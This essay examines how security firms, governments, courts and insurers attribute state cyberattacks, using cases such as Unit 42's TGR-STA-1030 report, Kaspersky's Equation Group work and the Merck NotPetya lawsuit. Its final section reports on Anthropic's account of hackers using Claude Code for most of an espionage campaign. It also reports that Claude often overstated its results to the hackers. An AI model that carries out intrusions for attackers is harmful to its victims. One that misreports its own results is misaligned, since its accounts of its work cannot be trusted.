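Security firms earn their money from protective software, investigations and private intelligence for subscribers. The reports that scholars count and journalists quote are free and serve as advertising. Unit 42's report of 5 February 2026 on an espionage group it called TGR-STA-1030 is typical. It gives a detailed account of how the group breaks into ministries. In the opening summary, the researchers say that customers of their parent company, Palo Alto Networks, are "better protected" from the group. The report ends with a list of the company's products and emergency telephone numbers for eight countries and regions.

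### What the business rewards

A firm gains more from describing a new hacking group than a known one, because whoever describes a group first gets to name it. Reports on famous adversaries attract journalists. Publishing indicators of compromise shows that the firm has real data, and a company that finds one in its own logs may well contact the firm. Speed also matters during an outbreak. ESET linked NotPetya to TeleBots within three days, and few newspapers would have covered the same finding a month later.

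These rewards can also encourage firms to claim too much. *Threat Attribution Framework*, in which the Japanese firm Trend Micro promotes its own method, lists "hype-driven labels" among the dangers of careless attribution and warns against borrowing whatever name another vendor already uses. But a commercial motive doesn't make a report false, and it gives firms that advertise by publishing good evidence a reason to collect it. Critics who called Anthropic's 2025 report marketing still had to examine its evidence.

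Firms also have reasons to keep quiet. Victims who hire investigators expect discretion, so Mandiant held back domain names that would have identified them. Unit 42 named Brazil's Ministry of Mines and Energy as a victim of TGR-STA-1030, but described most others only in general terms, such as "an Indonesian airline". A firm may not want to offend a government that controls a large market. It has even more reason not to offend its own government, which may be a customer, a source of tips and the former employer of many of its analysts. These incentives could produce some of the bias that Maschmeyer and colleagues measured, even if nobody orders analysts to leave anything out.

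### Mandiant's sale and the price of mistakes

Publishing also means giving up some of a firm's advantage, as Mandiant acknowledged when it released its APT1 report. The firm was tracking more than 20 such groups in China and had exposed one. In *Mandiant Verifies, but Don't Expect the Floodgates to Open*, Rich (2013) did not expect many similar reports, since each would reduce the firm's ability to help paying clients.

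Rich pointed out that people had criticised Mandiant for blaming China without showing its evidence. Concern for its reputation seems to have pushed the firm towards openness in this case.

In January 2014, FireEye announced that it had bought Mandiant for about $1 billion in cash and shares. The APT1 report had made Mandiant famous, but FireEye had other good reasons to buy it. FireEye sold equipment that detected malware on networks, while Mandiant had investigators and software for examining individual computers. FireEye had also just raised money on the stock market. Accusing the Chinese army did not scare off a buyer, but we cannot tell from the sale how much the accusation added to Mandiant's price. The combined company published reports on APT28 in 2014 and APT30 in 2015, so Rich was somewhat too pessimistic, although neither report described individual operators as the APT1 report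 had.

The evidence that a bad report hurts a firm's reputation is weak. Nine months after Norse blamed a former employee for the Sony breach, an investment arm of the accounting firm KPMG put $11.4 million into the company. Norse collapsed in early 2016, when it dismissed many of its staff and its chief executive left, but Brian Krebs's account describes much deeper problems than one bad attribution. CrowdStrike corrected its figures on Ukrainian howitzers in 2017 and raised more than $600 million when it went public two years later.

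Specialists were less forgiving. Stuart McClure dropped his joint report with Norse, and Robert M. Lee publicly rebutted its claims about Iran. Most customers can't make such judgements, and Bouwman and colleagues found that even professional buyers of threat intelligence relied on rules of thumb. But customers do notice when a product fails. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the company's shares lost around a third of their value within weeks. No large firm seems to have suffered a comparable loss from a mistaken attribution.

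### Palo Alto Networks and China

In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told domestic companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks. The story, which The Times of Israel published as *Beijing tells local firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software*, relied on two unnamed people, who said the authorities feared the software could send confidential information abroad.

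Bloomberg soon had better evidence because it had seen the directive. *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* (Lee, 2026) reports that the directive required organisations to find products from the listed firms and replace them with Chinese ones by the first half of the year. The directive also accused the firms of ties to intelligence agencies, without giving evidence. Bloomberg had also seen an earlier notice, dated 19 December 2025, in which a securities regulator singled out Palo Alto Networks as a company with "a US-Western intelligence background".

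Some of the listed firms had often accused China of hacking, and Palo Alto Networks had done so as recently as September 2025. The directive may have been a punishment for these accusations, but China had been trying to replace Western technology for years, and the list also included companies not known for accusing anyone. Four of the sixteen firms Lee named, including CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, said they sold nothing in China. Palo Alto Networks had five offices there.

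Unit 42 published its report on TGR-STA-1030 three weeks later. The group had broken into at least 70 organisations in 37 countries over the past year, and in November and December it had probed government systems in 155 countries. Unit 42 stated with high confidence that the group was "a state-aligned group that operates out of Asia". On the same day, Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) noted that the firm had not accused any government, though some targets resembled those of earlier Chinese attacks.

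Unit 42's high confidence applied to a very modest claim, since Asia has more than 40 countries. A reader could easily take the confidence rating as a sign of how much Unit 42 knew about the sponsor.

The report nevertheless contained several clues to the group's origin. The hackers' working hours fitted the time zone GMT+8, which covers China but also Malaysia, Mongolia and Taiwan, where the group had victims. One malicious file was originally called DiaoYu, Chinese for "fishing". The group had scanned Czech government systems in the weeks after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. When its relays failed, it sometimes connected directly from network AS9808, which Unit 42 said belonged to an internet provider "in the group's region". A public register lists the network's owner as China Mobile.

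About a week later, a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal reported that an earlier draft had connected the group to Beijing. The story again relied on two unnamed people, who said that Unit 42's researchers were confident of the link and that executives had ordered the change after the January ban because they feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. The sources did not name the executives or quote the draft.

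Palo Alto Networks replied that "attribution is irrelevant". Its spokeswoman, Nicole Hockin, later said that the wording had nothing to do with Chinese procurement rules and that any suggestion otherwise was "speculative and false". She said the company had chosen the language that would best inform and protect governments. In the remarks Reuters quoted, she disputed the alleged motive but did not deny that a draft had named China.

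It seems very likely that the researchers suspected China. Somebody deliberately wrote "an Asian nation" and "an Asian technology company" instead of giving shorter, specific names. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the rival firm SentinelOne, told Reuters that he considered the activity part of a broader pattern of Chinese campaigns. Unit 42 did have one innocent reason for caution, since it was still using a temporary label while it tried to identify a specific organisation. But an analyst can name a country without knowing which of its agencies is responsible, as Milton Mueller, a critic of Mandiant, more or less did in 2013. The evidence about the executives' motive is much weaker, because it consists of two anonymous accounts against the company's denial.

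Whether attribution matters depends on the reader. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published 12 internet addresses, 12 domain names and 11 file hashes, which are equally useful whatever the culprit's nationality. It also told the victims about the break-ins, and may have told them more in private. But much of its report connects the intrusions to elections, mining disputes and trade talks, and readers need to know whose interests are at stake to understand those connections. DomainTools' *conceptualizing a continuum of cyber threat attribution* rejects the idea that attribution must be either full or absent, and the Unit 42 report is a good example of partial attribution.

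The Strategist's *If we can't name China's cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves*, an opinion article from an Australian think tank, opposes such silence. It contrasts Palo Alto Networks with Google, which within days named China as the most active source of cyber threats, even though its subsidiary Mandiant was also on the banned list. The article concedes that firms must consider their staff and clients, but argues that the public will be misinformed if firms decide which threats to describe plainly based on commercial risk. It therefore proposes rewarding firms that name culprits. For example, Australia, Britain and the United States could exclude companies with operations in China from joint work on advanced military technology.

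The account of commercial pressure is more convincing than the proposal to counter it with defence contracts. A firm that named China to win a contract would be no more independent than one that left China out to keep its offices in Shanghai. Such contracts would give firms another reason not to publish anything about the governments awarding them.

Thomas Rid, whose work with Ben Buchanan on attribution appears earlier, told Reuters that a company with local employees has to ask whether an accusation would put them at risk. Reuters had found more than 70 people on LinkedIn who said they worked for Palo Alto Networks in China. If executives did make the change, protecting these employees could have been a respectable reason for it.

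On 6 August the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review of the products that Palo Alto Networks sells in the country. The state news agency Xinhua reported that the regulator wanted to protect critical infrastructure and national security (*China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products*, 2026). The regulator mentioned no particular flaw or incident and set no timetable (Paganini, *Palo Alto Networks Faces China Cybersecurity Review Amid Rising Tech Tensions*, 2026). The company said the review had not affected its business in the region so far.

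The February report is only one possible reason for the review. *China launches review of Palo Alto Networks* (Hess, 2026) linked the review to tensions with the United States over technology supply chains and AI. Chinese competitors such as Huawei and H3C would also gain if Palo Alto Networks left. *【解局】对美国派拓公司进行安全审查有何深意？* (倪, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Qin An of Tianjin University as saying that the review was necessary for national security and not merely a countermeasure in the trade dispute. Qin mentioned American infiltration of Chinese networks but not Unit 42's report.

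China opened a similar review of the American chip maker Micron in March 2023 and soon declared the company's products a serious risk. According to Paganini, Micron eventually withdrew its data-centre products from the country.

If the executives did remove China's name to avoid retaliation, the regulator still opened a review soon afterward. Nobody can tell whether a blunter report would have brought the review sooner or endangered somebody in the Shanghai office. The controversy did not visibly hurt the company with investors. MarketWatch reported in November that the company's shares had nearly doubled during the year, as investors expected AI to increase demand for security products (*Palo Alto Networks' stock gets a fresh AI-fueled boost from earnings*, 2026).

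### Kaspersky and the American bans

Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow, has exposed several operations that an American firm would have been less likely to publish. In 2012 it described Flame, espionage malware that had infected computers mostly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. In February 2015 it described the Equation Group, whose tools could rewrite a hard disk's built-in software so that the malware survived even after the owner erased the disk. Kaspersky showed that one of the group's worms had used two of Stuxnet's zero-days before Stuxnet did. It did not name the NSA, but most readers concluded that the group was part of the agency.

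Kaspersky's published research covers more than the operations of Russia's adversaries. In 2013 the company reported on Red October, a campaign by Russian-speaking developers, and in 2014 on Turla, a group that Western governments attribute to the FSB. Its analysis of Olympic Destroyer cleared a North Korean group of an attack that American prosecutors later blamed on Russian officers. But the company usually identifies the language that intruders speak without naming a country.

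In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. It cited ties between company officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could force the company to cooperate. Congress passed a law banning government use of the products that December. In June 2024 the Department of Commerce banned sales to all American customers.

The most specific allegation against Kaspersky came in October 2017, when American newspapers, citing unnamed sources, reported that Russian spies had used the company's antivirus software to find secret NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky said instead that its software had detected Equation Group malware on a home computer in the United States in 2014 and automatically copied an archive for analysis. According to the company, Eugene Kaspersky ordered the copy deleted once an analyst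 recognised secret source code in it. The US government has not published evidence that the company knowingly helped Russian intelligence.

In both accounts, the software took the files. An antivirus company finds unknown malware by copying suspicious files from its customers' machines, and the same function could help a spy. The American government could therefore reasonably worry about Kaspersky without proof of wrongdoing. China's directive of January 2026 applied the same reasoning to American software, and a Chinese bank has much the same reason to worry as an American government agency. The bans don't show that either country was punishing a firm for its reports.

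### American and Chinese firms on American operations

American firms tend to avoid attributing operations to their own government, as Romanosky and Boudreaux observed, but they do sometimes publish research on American tools. In April 2017, a month after WikiLeaks released documents on the CIA's hacking methods, Symantec matched the documents to a group it had been tracking as Longhorn, which had attacked at least 40 targets in 16 countries. Symantec described the group as North American and did not name the CIA. Unit 42 similarly identified a region instead of a country, although Asia has more intelligence agencies than North America. American firms also published the fast16 research in 2026, when the sabotage program was more than 20 years old and unlikely to be part of a current operation.

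Chinese firms have been much more direct about the United States, though their evidence varies widely in quality. The strongest may be from Pangu Lab, which described a backdoor called Bvp47 in February 2022. Its researchers had found the program on a Chinese computer in 2013, but it obeyed only commands from someone with a particular secret key. They later found that key among the tools that the Shadow Brokers had stolen from the Equation Group. The backdoor was in use years before the leak, when outsiders should not have had the key, so the key is good evidence that the backdoor and the stolen tools belonged to the same group. Separate leaked documents connect the tools to the NSA.

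In September 2022, the security company 360 and a Chinese government virus centre accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They listed 41 tools, some identical to leaked ones. They also reported that the intruders worked American office hours and took weekends and American public holidays off. American prosecutors had used similar office-hours evidence against Chinese officers, and such evidence is just as easy to fake against Americans. The matching tools are persuasive evidence only for intrusions before the leak, because anybody could download them afterwards.

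In 2024, SentinelOne examined a series of such accusations and complained that Chinese firms mostly recycled leaked American documents and rarely published technical evidence of their own. The Chinese firm Antiy, whose analysts had written many of the reports, replied that the United States and the West had long exaggerated China's cyber capabilities to win huge budgets for their intelligence agencies and military-industrial complexes, and that China's analysts now faced ridicule for lacking skill. Antiy added that investigating American intelligence agencies was very hard. That is surely true, but outsiders still need technical evidence to check the results.

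The standard behind SentinelOne's complaint is fair, though Western accusers don't always meet it either. Britain and the United States published no technical evidence when they blamed Russia for NotPetya. An accusation based on a leak may still be correct. The bigger weakness of the Chinese firms' reports is that the firms do not appear to have publicly made any accusation against their own government, so readers can't tell how they would treat evidence against it.

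### Exposing an operation against terrorists

All of these firms find it easier to expose a rival country's spies than their own country's. Deciding whether to publish is harder still when the spies may be doing something that most people would support. In March 2018 Kaspersky published a report on Slingshot, malware that had spied on about 100 computers since at least 2012. Most were in Kenya and Yemen, with others in countries such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia. In some cases the attackers first took over a router made by the Latvian company MikroTik and added a malicious file to it. When an administrator opened the program for managing the router, the program automatically downloaded and ran files from the router, including the malicious one. Text in the code suggested that its developers spoke English, but Kaspersky did not name a country.

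Less than two weeks later, CyberScoop reported, citing unnamed current and former intelligence officials, that Slingshot was an American military operation against members of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, who often used computers in internet cafés. The officials expected the military to abandon the operation's infrastructure and worried that the loss of surveillance could lead to soldiers' deaths. Kaspersky said it did not know who was behind Slingshot and that its products detected malware whatever its origin.

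If the officials were telling the truth, the report did real harm. Kaspersky could have foreseen some of it, since an English-speaking government watching individuals in Yemen and Somalia might well be looking for terrorists. But a malware sample doesn't show whether its target is a bomb-maker or an opposition lawyer, and Kaspersky said that some of the victims were government institutions. Almost every government that spies on dissidents calls some of them terrorists. A firm that made an exception for one government would have to decide which others deserved one, and it would be selling its customers protection that secretly ignored some malware.

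As a compromise, Kaspersky could have added detection of Slingshot to its antivirus software and told MikroTik how the attack worked, without publishing anything. Some of the operation would have survived, because targets who used other software would not have known what to look for. But other victims would also have remained unaware, including any whom the Americans had no good reason to watch. Detection alone can also do harm, because an antivirus alert warns a terrorist that his laptop may be compromised. The officials' complaint therefore applied partly to Kaspersky's products, and not only to its report.

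Google later faced a similar choice. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2021 that Google had exposed a hacking campaign that used 11 previously unknown flaws, and that the hackers were Western government operatives working against terrorists. Google's staff had disagreed about what to do, but the company made sure the flaws were fixed and published the technical details without saying who was responsible or whom they had targeted. Leaving the flaws open would have endangered everyone who used the affected phones and computers, including people in the country that ran the operation. The same argument applies to Kaspersky, although its being Russian made it easier for American critics to suspect another motive.

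### Whether rivals fill each other's gaps

If each firm tends to spare its own government, firms from rival countries should together expose more than any one of them would. Past cases give this argument some support. A company in Minsk found Stuxnet, and American, Russian and German analysts studied it. The Russian firm Kaspersky described the Equation Group, the American firm Mandiant described APT1, and the Chinese firm Pangu Lab found a backdoor that no American firm had much reason to publish. Chinese and Russian reports, read with suitable caution, are therefore useful alongside American ones for learning what the NSA does.

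Firms from rival powers can share the same blind spots. Neither an American firm nor a Chinese one has much to gain from exposing a Gulf monarchy that spies on exiled journalists, so adding a vendor from a rival power would not fill that gap. Firms also publish for both political effect and commercial advantage, so combining their biased reports does not produce an unbiased count of state operations.

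The bans make this problem worse. Kaspersky now collects telemetry from far fewer American machines, and American firms may soon collect it from hardly any in China. Each side's firms will still be able to see attacks on their own customers and accuse the other side of them. The bans may not reduce coverage much, because firms that watch different machines find different operations, but they will make it harder for firms to check each other's findings, which requires seeing the same evidence. Symantec and Kaspersky could correct each other's accounts of Stuxnet because both had copies of the worm, and ESET and CERT Polska could usefully disagree about the attack on Poland because they held some of the same files. American and Chinese firms that can't sell in each other's countries will have fewer chances to check each other's work unless they publish their samples.

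## How governments, courts and insurers use private findings

A security firm can do little more than accuse a government. Governments can also bring charges, freeze bank accounts, expel diplomats and add intelligence that no firm has. But making an accusation is riskier for them, because the details may reveal how an agency got its information, and people expect a government that accuses another to act.

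In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, the American law professor Kristen Eichensehr found that firms are faster and more detailed than governments, and more willing to expose operations that governments would rather not discuss. One example is the theft of security-clearance files on 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The United States never formally accused China. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" and that the United States would have done the same. CrowdStrike did blame China, reportedly using technical information from the US government. If that is true, the government helped a private firm publish an accusation that it never formally made itself.

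The journalist Shane Harris reported that Mandiant, too, received government information for its APT1 report, although the firm said it had relied only on its own observations and public sources. If Harris is right, the officials who later told Mandiant that its attribution was correct may partly have been confirming information the government had supplied. At least six firms have notified the US government before publishing reports. Eichensehr warns that such contacts make it hard for an accused state to tell whether a firm's report is independent of the government.

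### Who speaks first

In June 2016, CrowdStrike blamed Russia for the break-in at the Democratic National Committee, which had hired the firm. Other firms soon agreed after analysing malware samples and internet addresses. The US government made the same accusation in October, a month before the presidential election, and imposed sanctions in December. Prosecutors charged twelve GRU officers in July 2018, and Britain, Australia and New Zealand added their own attributions that October. Because CrowdStrike did not wait for the government, voters who followed the news had about four extra months to consider the accusation.

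Governments tend to speak first when their evidence comes from places private firms can't reach. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) describes how the Netherlands caught GRU officers who had travelled there to hack the international chemical weapons watchdog. The Dutch seized the officers' equipment, which showed that one of them had also targeted the investigation into the shooting down of Flight MH17. But governments may also speak first without publishing evidence. In February 2020 Britain declared the GRU "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible for attacks on Georgian websites and broadcasters, and neither Britain nor its allies gave any evidence. The Czech foreign ministry admitted that it did not have the primary forensic evidence, but it joined the condemnation and saw no reason to doubt its allies.

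Governments and private companies sometimes work in parallel. When six governments blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware in December 2017, the White House also cited Microsoft and Facebook, which had acted on their own initiative to disrupt North Korean hackers.

Government agencies now publish the kind of technical detail that once came mainly from firms. On 8 October 2026, ten agencies from seven countries issued the FBI's advisory *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). The agencies say Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company, has links to the government and enables hackers to steal data from organisations around the world. The evidence came from several FBI investigations. Nearly 40 of the advisory's 58 pages list indicators of compromise, which readers can also download in a format that works with security software.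 Readers can't use these indicators to check the company's links to Beijing.

### What each step requires

Firms, prosecutors and foreign ministries judge the strength of their evidence by different standards, and they are often trying to prove different things.

| Step | Standard | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| A firm reports "high confidence" | The firm's own definition | Other analysts, if the firm publishes its evidence |
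| The US Treasury imposes sanctions | A "reasonable basis" | A court, which defers heavily to the Treasury |
| An American grand jury indicts | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability | A trial court, if the defendant ever appears |
| An American court convicts | Beyond reasonable doubt | A higher court |
| The International Court of Justice holds a state responsible | Varies; "fully conclusive" for the gravest charges | The court itself hears both sides |
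| A state takes countermeasures | No agreed standard beyond acting reasonably | Usually nobody beforehand |

American intelligence agencies define their confidence levels in legal terms. Their 2018 guide defines "high confidence" as evidence beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative, and "moderate confidence" as clear and convincing evidence. Taken literally, moderate confidence would require stronger evidence than an indictment does. Eichensehr doubts that analysts and judges mean the same thing by these phrases, and no judge reviews how analysts use them.

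An indictment is weaker legal proof than its detail suggests. A US Justice Department official has said that prosecutors bring cybercrime charges only when they can prove them beyond reasonable doubt in court, but the charges against Chinese officers over APT1 and Russian officers over NotPetya have never been tried. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, would probably not treat these indictments as strong evidence. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, it said that as a general rule it could give no weight to the mere inclusion of charges in an indictment.

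### From a hacking group to a responsible state

Even a perfect technical identification may not make a state legally responsible. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), written by two Chinese and two European lawyers, distinguishes technical attribution, which traces an operation, from political attribution, in which a government publicly blames somebody. Legal attribution is a separate step that makes the hackers' conduct count as the state's own. The rules for it come mostly from articles that a United Nations commission of lawyers completed in 2001.

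State responsibility is clearest when an official body, such as an army, carries out the operation. If officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 released NotPetya as part of their duties, Russia is responsible for the attack, even if they exceeded their orders. The hard part is proving that the hacking group behind the attack is that unit.

Holding a state responsible for private hackers takes more than identifying them. Suppose investigators trace the intrusions at the three ship-brokers to a software company in Moscow and discover that a Russian agency pays it. The company's conduct counts as Russia's only if the company was using governmental powers that Russian law gave it, if Russia openly adopted the operation as its own, or if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Most lawyers and courts read "control" as effective control, a test from a 1986 judgment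 on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The agency would have to control this particular operation from beginning to end and be able to stop it. Funding the company, giving it tools or letting it go unpunished would not be enough.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, overall control, which is met if a state supported an organised armed group and helped with the general planning of its activities. Some lawyers think this suits hacking better, since governments can deliberately keep their involvement just below effective control. Chen and colleagues reply that the tribunal devised the test for armed groups, which many loose bands of hackers hardly resemble, and that states have not yet accepted it for cyber operations.

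The phrase "government-linked" in the October advisory does not show whether either test is met. A security firm usually cannot determine this either, because telemetry does not show who could have told a contractor to stop.

The conduct must also break international law. Spying generally doesn't, although it breaks the law of the country spied upon. This makes it hard to justify answering espionage like the SolarWinds campaign with countermeasures, which are acts that would be illegal if the other state had not broken international law first. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong culprit may itself break international law. A firm that misjudges a group doesn't face that risk, which is one reason a ministry should want more than a vendor's report before it retaliates. A state may respond with force only if it has suffered an armed attack, and there is some support for requiring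 clear and convincing evidence of that.

Chen and colleagues disagreed among themselves about evidence that a state obtains illegally, for example by hacking the suspect's computers. The Chinese lawyers thought a state should not base a public accusation on it. The Europeans thought a state could if the accusation was correct, but would have to answer for how it got the evidence. Governments can avoid this dispute by using private findings, because much of a firm's telemetry comes from customers who agreed to provide it.

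### Eichensehr's proposal

International law does not currently require a government to publish evidence when it accuses another of a cyberattack. Eichensehr thinks it should. Under her proposal, a state could still keep quiet about an attack, but if it publicly blamed another state, it would have to disclose enough evidence for outsiders to cross-check the claim, perhaps by repeating the analysis or combining the published evidence with their own. The evidence would have to show that the accusation was more likely true than not. This minimum would apply whatever the accuser planned to do next, and more serious accusations would need more evidence.

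Her best argument concerns the rules that states are still working out for cyberspace. Suppose a city loses power and the national government falsely blames a rival state's hackers without publishing any evidence. The rival then has no evidence to refute. The accuser cites the supposed attack as proof that states treat power grids as legitimate targets, and attacks one itself. This would be harder if other governments refused to accept accusations made without evidence.

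States have resisted a legal duty to publish evidence when they accuse another state of a cyber operation. In 2015 a United Nations group that included China, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed that such accusations "should be substantiated", but not how. The legal adviser to the US State Department said in 2016 that publishing evidence was a policy choice, and Britain, France and the Netherlands later took the same position. These statements have legal effect because a custom becomes international law only if states follow it because they believe they must. A government that publishes evidence while denying any duty to do so therefore helps to prevent the duty from arising. China and Russia favour substantiation, which is in their interest because they are often the accused and would learn how their accusers had caught them. But Chen and colleagues found that none of the states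 that have published their views on international law in cyberspace says that the law requires disclosure.

The main objection to disclosure is that it would expose secret sources. A government that describes an intercepted call will probably be unable to intercept another. Eichensehr accepts this concern but points to the detail in American indictments and private reports, which shows that an accuser can often publish a good deal safely. A government could also cite a firm's findings instead of its own secret source.

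This reply is weaker when it comes to moving from accusing a group to accusing a state. With NotPetya, governments took that step, probably relying on intelligence. A strict cross-checking rule would therefore require disclosure just where governments are least willing to give it.

Eichensehr calls Mandiant's APT1 report the "gold standard" for such evidence, but outsiders could check only part of it, and its last step, linking the hackers to Unit 61398, was a disputed inference. If that report meets the rule, the rule is less demanding than it seems. A better rule might require the accuser to say which steps others can check and which they must take on trust.

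The dispute over the Sony hack suggests that even a modest expectation of evidence is useful. The FBI at first published so little evidence against North Korea that Bruce Schneier, among others, was "deeply skeptical". The critics' doubts led the bureau to release better evidence, disclosing that the hackers had mistakenly revealed internet addresses that only North Korea used. The political scientist Florian Egloff, who has studied this and other contested attributions, wants academics to take a larger part in judging them.

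### Proposals for an independent body

Others would rather have a trusted institution examine the evidence. Eichensehr compares four proposals, which differ mainly in how large a role they give governments. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested a council of states that would hear the accused state's defence and could rule on damages. In 2016 Microsoft proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its experts would come from governments, companies and universities, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council would be represented.

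In 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation, another American think tank, went further and proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would exclude governments altogether. Microsoft funded their report, *Stateless Attribution*. In the consortium, technical experts from companies and universities would work with specialists in law and policy from many countries. RAND feared that state members would withhold evidence, distort the findings to suit themselves and discourage the consortium from investigating their own operations. A University of Washington group proposed a similar body the same year, to be run by the private sector.

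None of these bodies has replaced the present practice. The CyberPeace Institute, which started work in 2019, took on part of the task by helping civilian victims and investigating attacks, but it planned not to blame particular states. Disputes between governments would carry over into any body that included them, but a body that excluded them would lack the intelligence needed for the hardest cases. China, whose officials have often said that attribution is nearly impossible, has little reason to join, and without China much of the world could dismiss the findings as Western. Firms also have little reason to help, because they would be giving away evidence that now brings them publicity and customers.

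Eichensehr would welcome an international body as one of many attributors, who can publish when they are ready and check one another's findings. Her case is persuasive on speed but less so on checking, because firms often hold different evidence, and several governments endorsing one ally's intelligence have not checked it themselves. An international body would be most useful to a small country with little intelligence capacity and no money for investigators. Eichensehr's proposed rule might otherwise prevent such a country from accusing anyone.

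### When money depends on the culprit

Civil courts may also have to consider who was behind a hack when victims sue for damages. After the OPM theft, federal employees sued over the loss of their data, and in 2019 a US appeals court considered whether they faced a real risk of identity theft. The majority concluded that they did, but a dissenting judge thought the thieves were more likely to be foreign spies, who would have no interest in identity theft.

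Much more money was at stake after NotPetya. The malware entered the American drug company Merck through M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian accounting program. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers in 90 seconds and over 40,000 in all, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's decision in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Merck had "all risks" property insurance that covered damage to data and software, but the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

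The insurers expressly raised this exclusion in March 2018, a month after Britain and the United States had blamed Russia, and most refused to pay that August. They also had a private attribution from their consultant, Kroll, which had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia had very likely organised the attack. By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still disputing $699,475,000.

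Merck won at trial and on appeal without proving who had attacked it. In December 2021 the trial judge held that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. The judge noted that insurers knew states carried out cyberattacks but had not changed their wording. The appeals court agreed in May 2023. In New Jersey an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly. The insurers argued that "hostile" included any government act that showed ill will. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to an attack on a civilian accounting software supplier and its civilian customers, whoever was behind it.

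The judges looked at how older cases had interpreted "hostile". In one, a milk plant near Saigon lost its insurance coverage for a fire started by a flare from a military aircraft, because the flare was part of a combat operation. In another, an airline kept its coverage after hijackers blew up its plane.

The parties disputed who was responsible, but the trial court did not need to decide, so the ruling did not clear Russia or find the evidence against it weak. The appeals court declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, leaving open the possibility that some could count as warlike. An attack on an army's communications during an invasion could well produce a different result.

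Merck settled with its insurers in January 2024, just before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) noted that a ruling could have set a national precedent. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The food company Mondelez and its insurer, Zurich, settled a similar dispute over losses of about $100 million in 2022, before any verdict.

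Insurers have since rewritten the clauses. From March 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks and to state how the parties would decide which state was responsible. The New Jersey judges avoided that question, but a court applying such a policy would have to answer it by weighing reports like Kroll's. A company's claim could depend on whether a government had chosen to name the attacker or, as with the OPM theft, to keep quiet.

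## AI developers' reports of state misuse: evidence from their own logs

The security firms in the earlier cases worked from victims' machines or from servers the hackers had used. Hackers who run an operation through a commercial AI model also leave records with the company that provides it. That company receives their requests and can log the account, the time, the connecting address, the instructions, the model's replies and any commands the model issues. If a ship-broker is hacked, the security firm it calls in may find a malicious program, while the AI developer may have a record of somebody asking for that program, testing it and choosing the broker as a target.

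OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published reports based on such records since early 2024, but the best-known example came from its rival Anthropic.

### The GTG-1002 report

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it, closing accounts and warning affected organisations. It labelled the group GTG-1002, for "generative threat group".

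Anthropic claimed that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. In a shorter summary with the same title, it estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, while Claude searched networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

Anthropic estimated that humans did 10–20% of the work, based on the pace, number and pattern of requests. At the peak there were often several requests a second, far more than a person could make by hand. This is good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script can work that fast too, so the pace alone does not show how many of the decisions Claude made. Anthropic also did not define a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and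 the operator for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is only about 3–5%, so the 10–20% estimate must measure something other than time.

The summary at first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The founder of a security company used the wrong figure in his SC Media column, *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, to ask how the hackers had paid for so much computing. He had no published data to check the figure against.

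Claude also often overstated its results to the hackers, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. This is an unusual problem for investigators, because a server's log normally records what happened, while a model's log mixes the commands it issued with its own description of the results, which may be false. The output of the hacking tools, which also passes through the model, and the victims' records would help investigators check those descriptions. Anthropic wrote that it had "validated" a handful of intrusions but did not explain how.

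The report describes each phase of the operation, but it names no victims or hacking tools and contains no internet addresses, domains or file hashes. Its summary attributes the operation to China with "high confidence", but the report gives no reason for that attribution.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without indicators of compromise, other organisations could not tell whether the same hackers had attacked them. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the AI lab's report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing products already detected the techniques it described.

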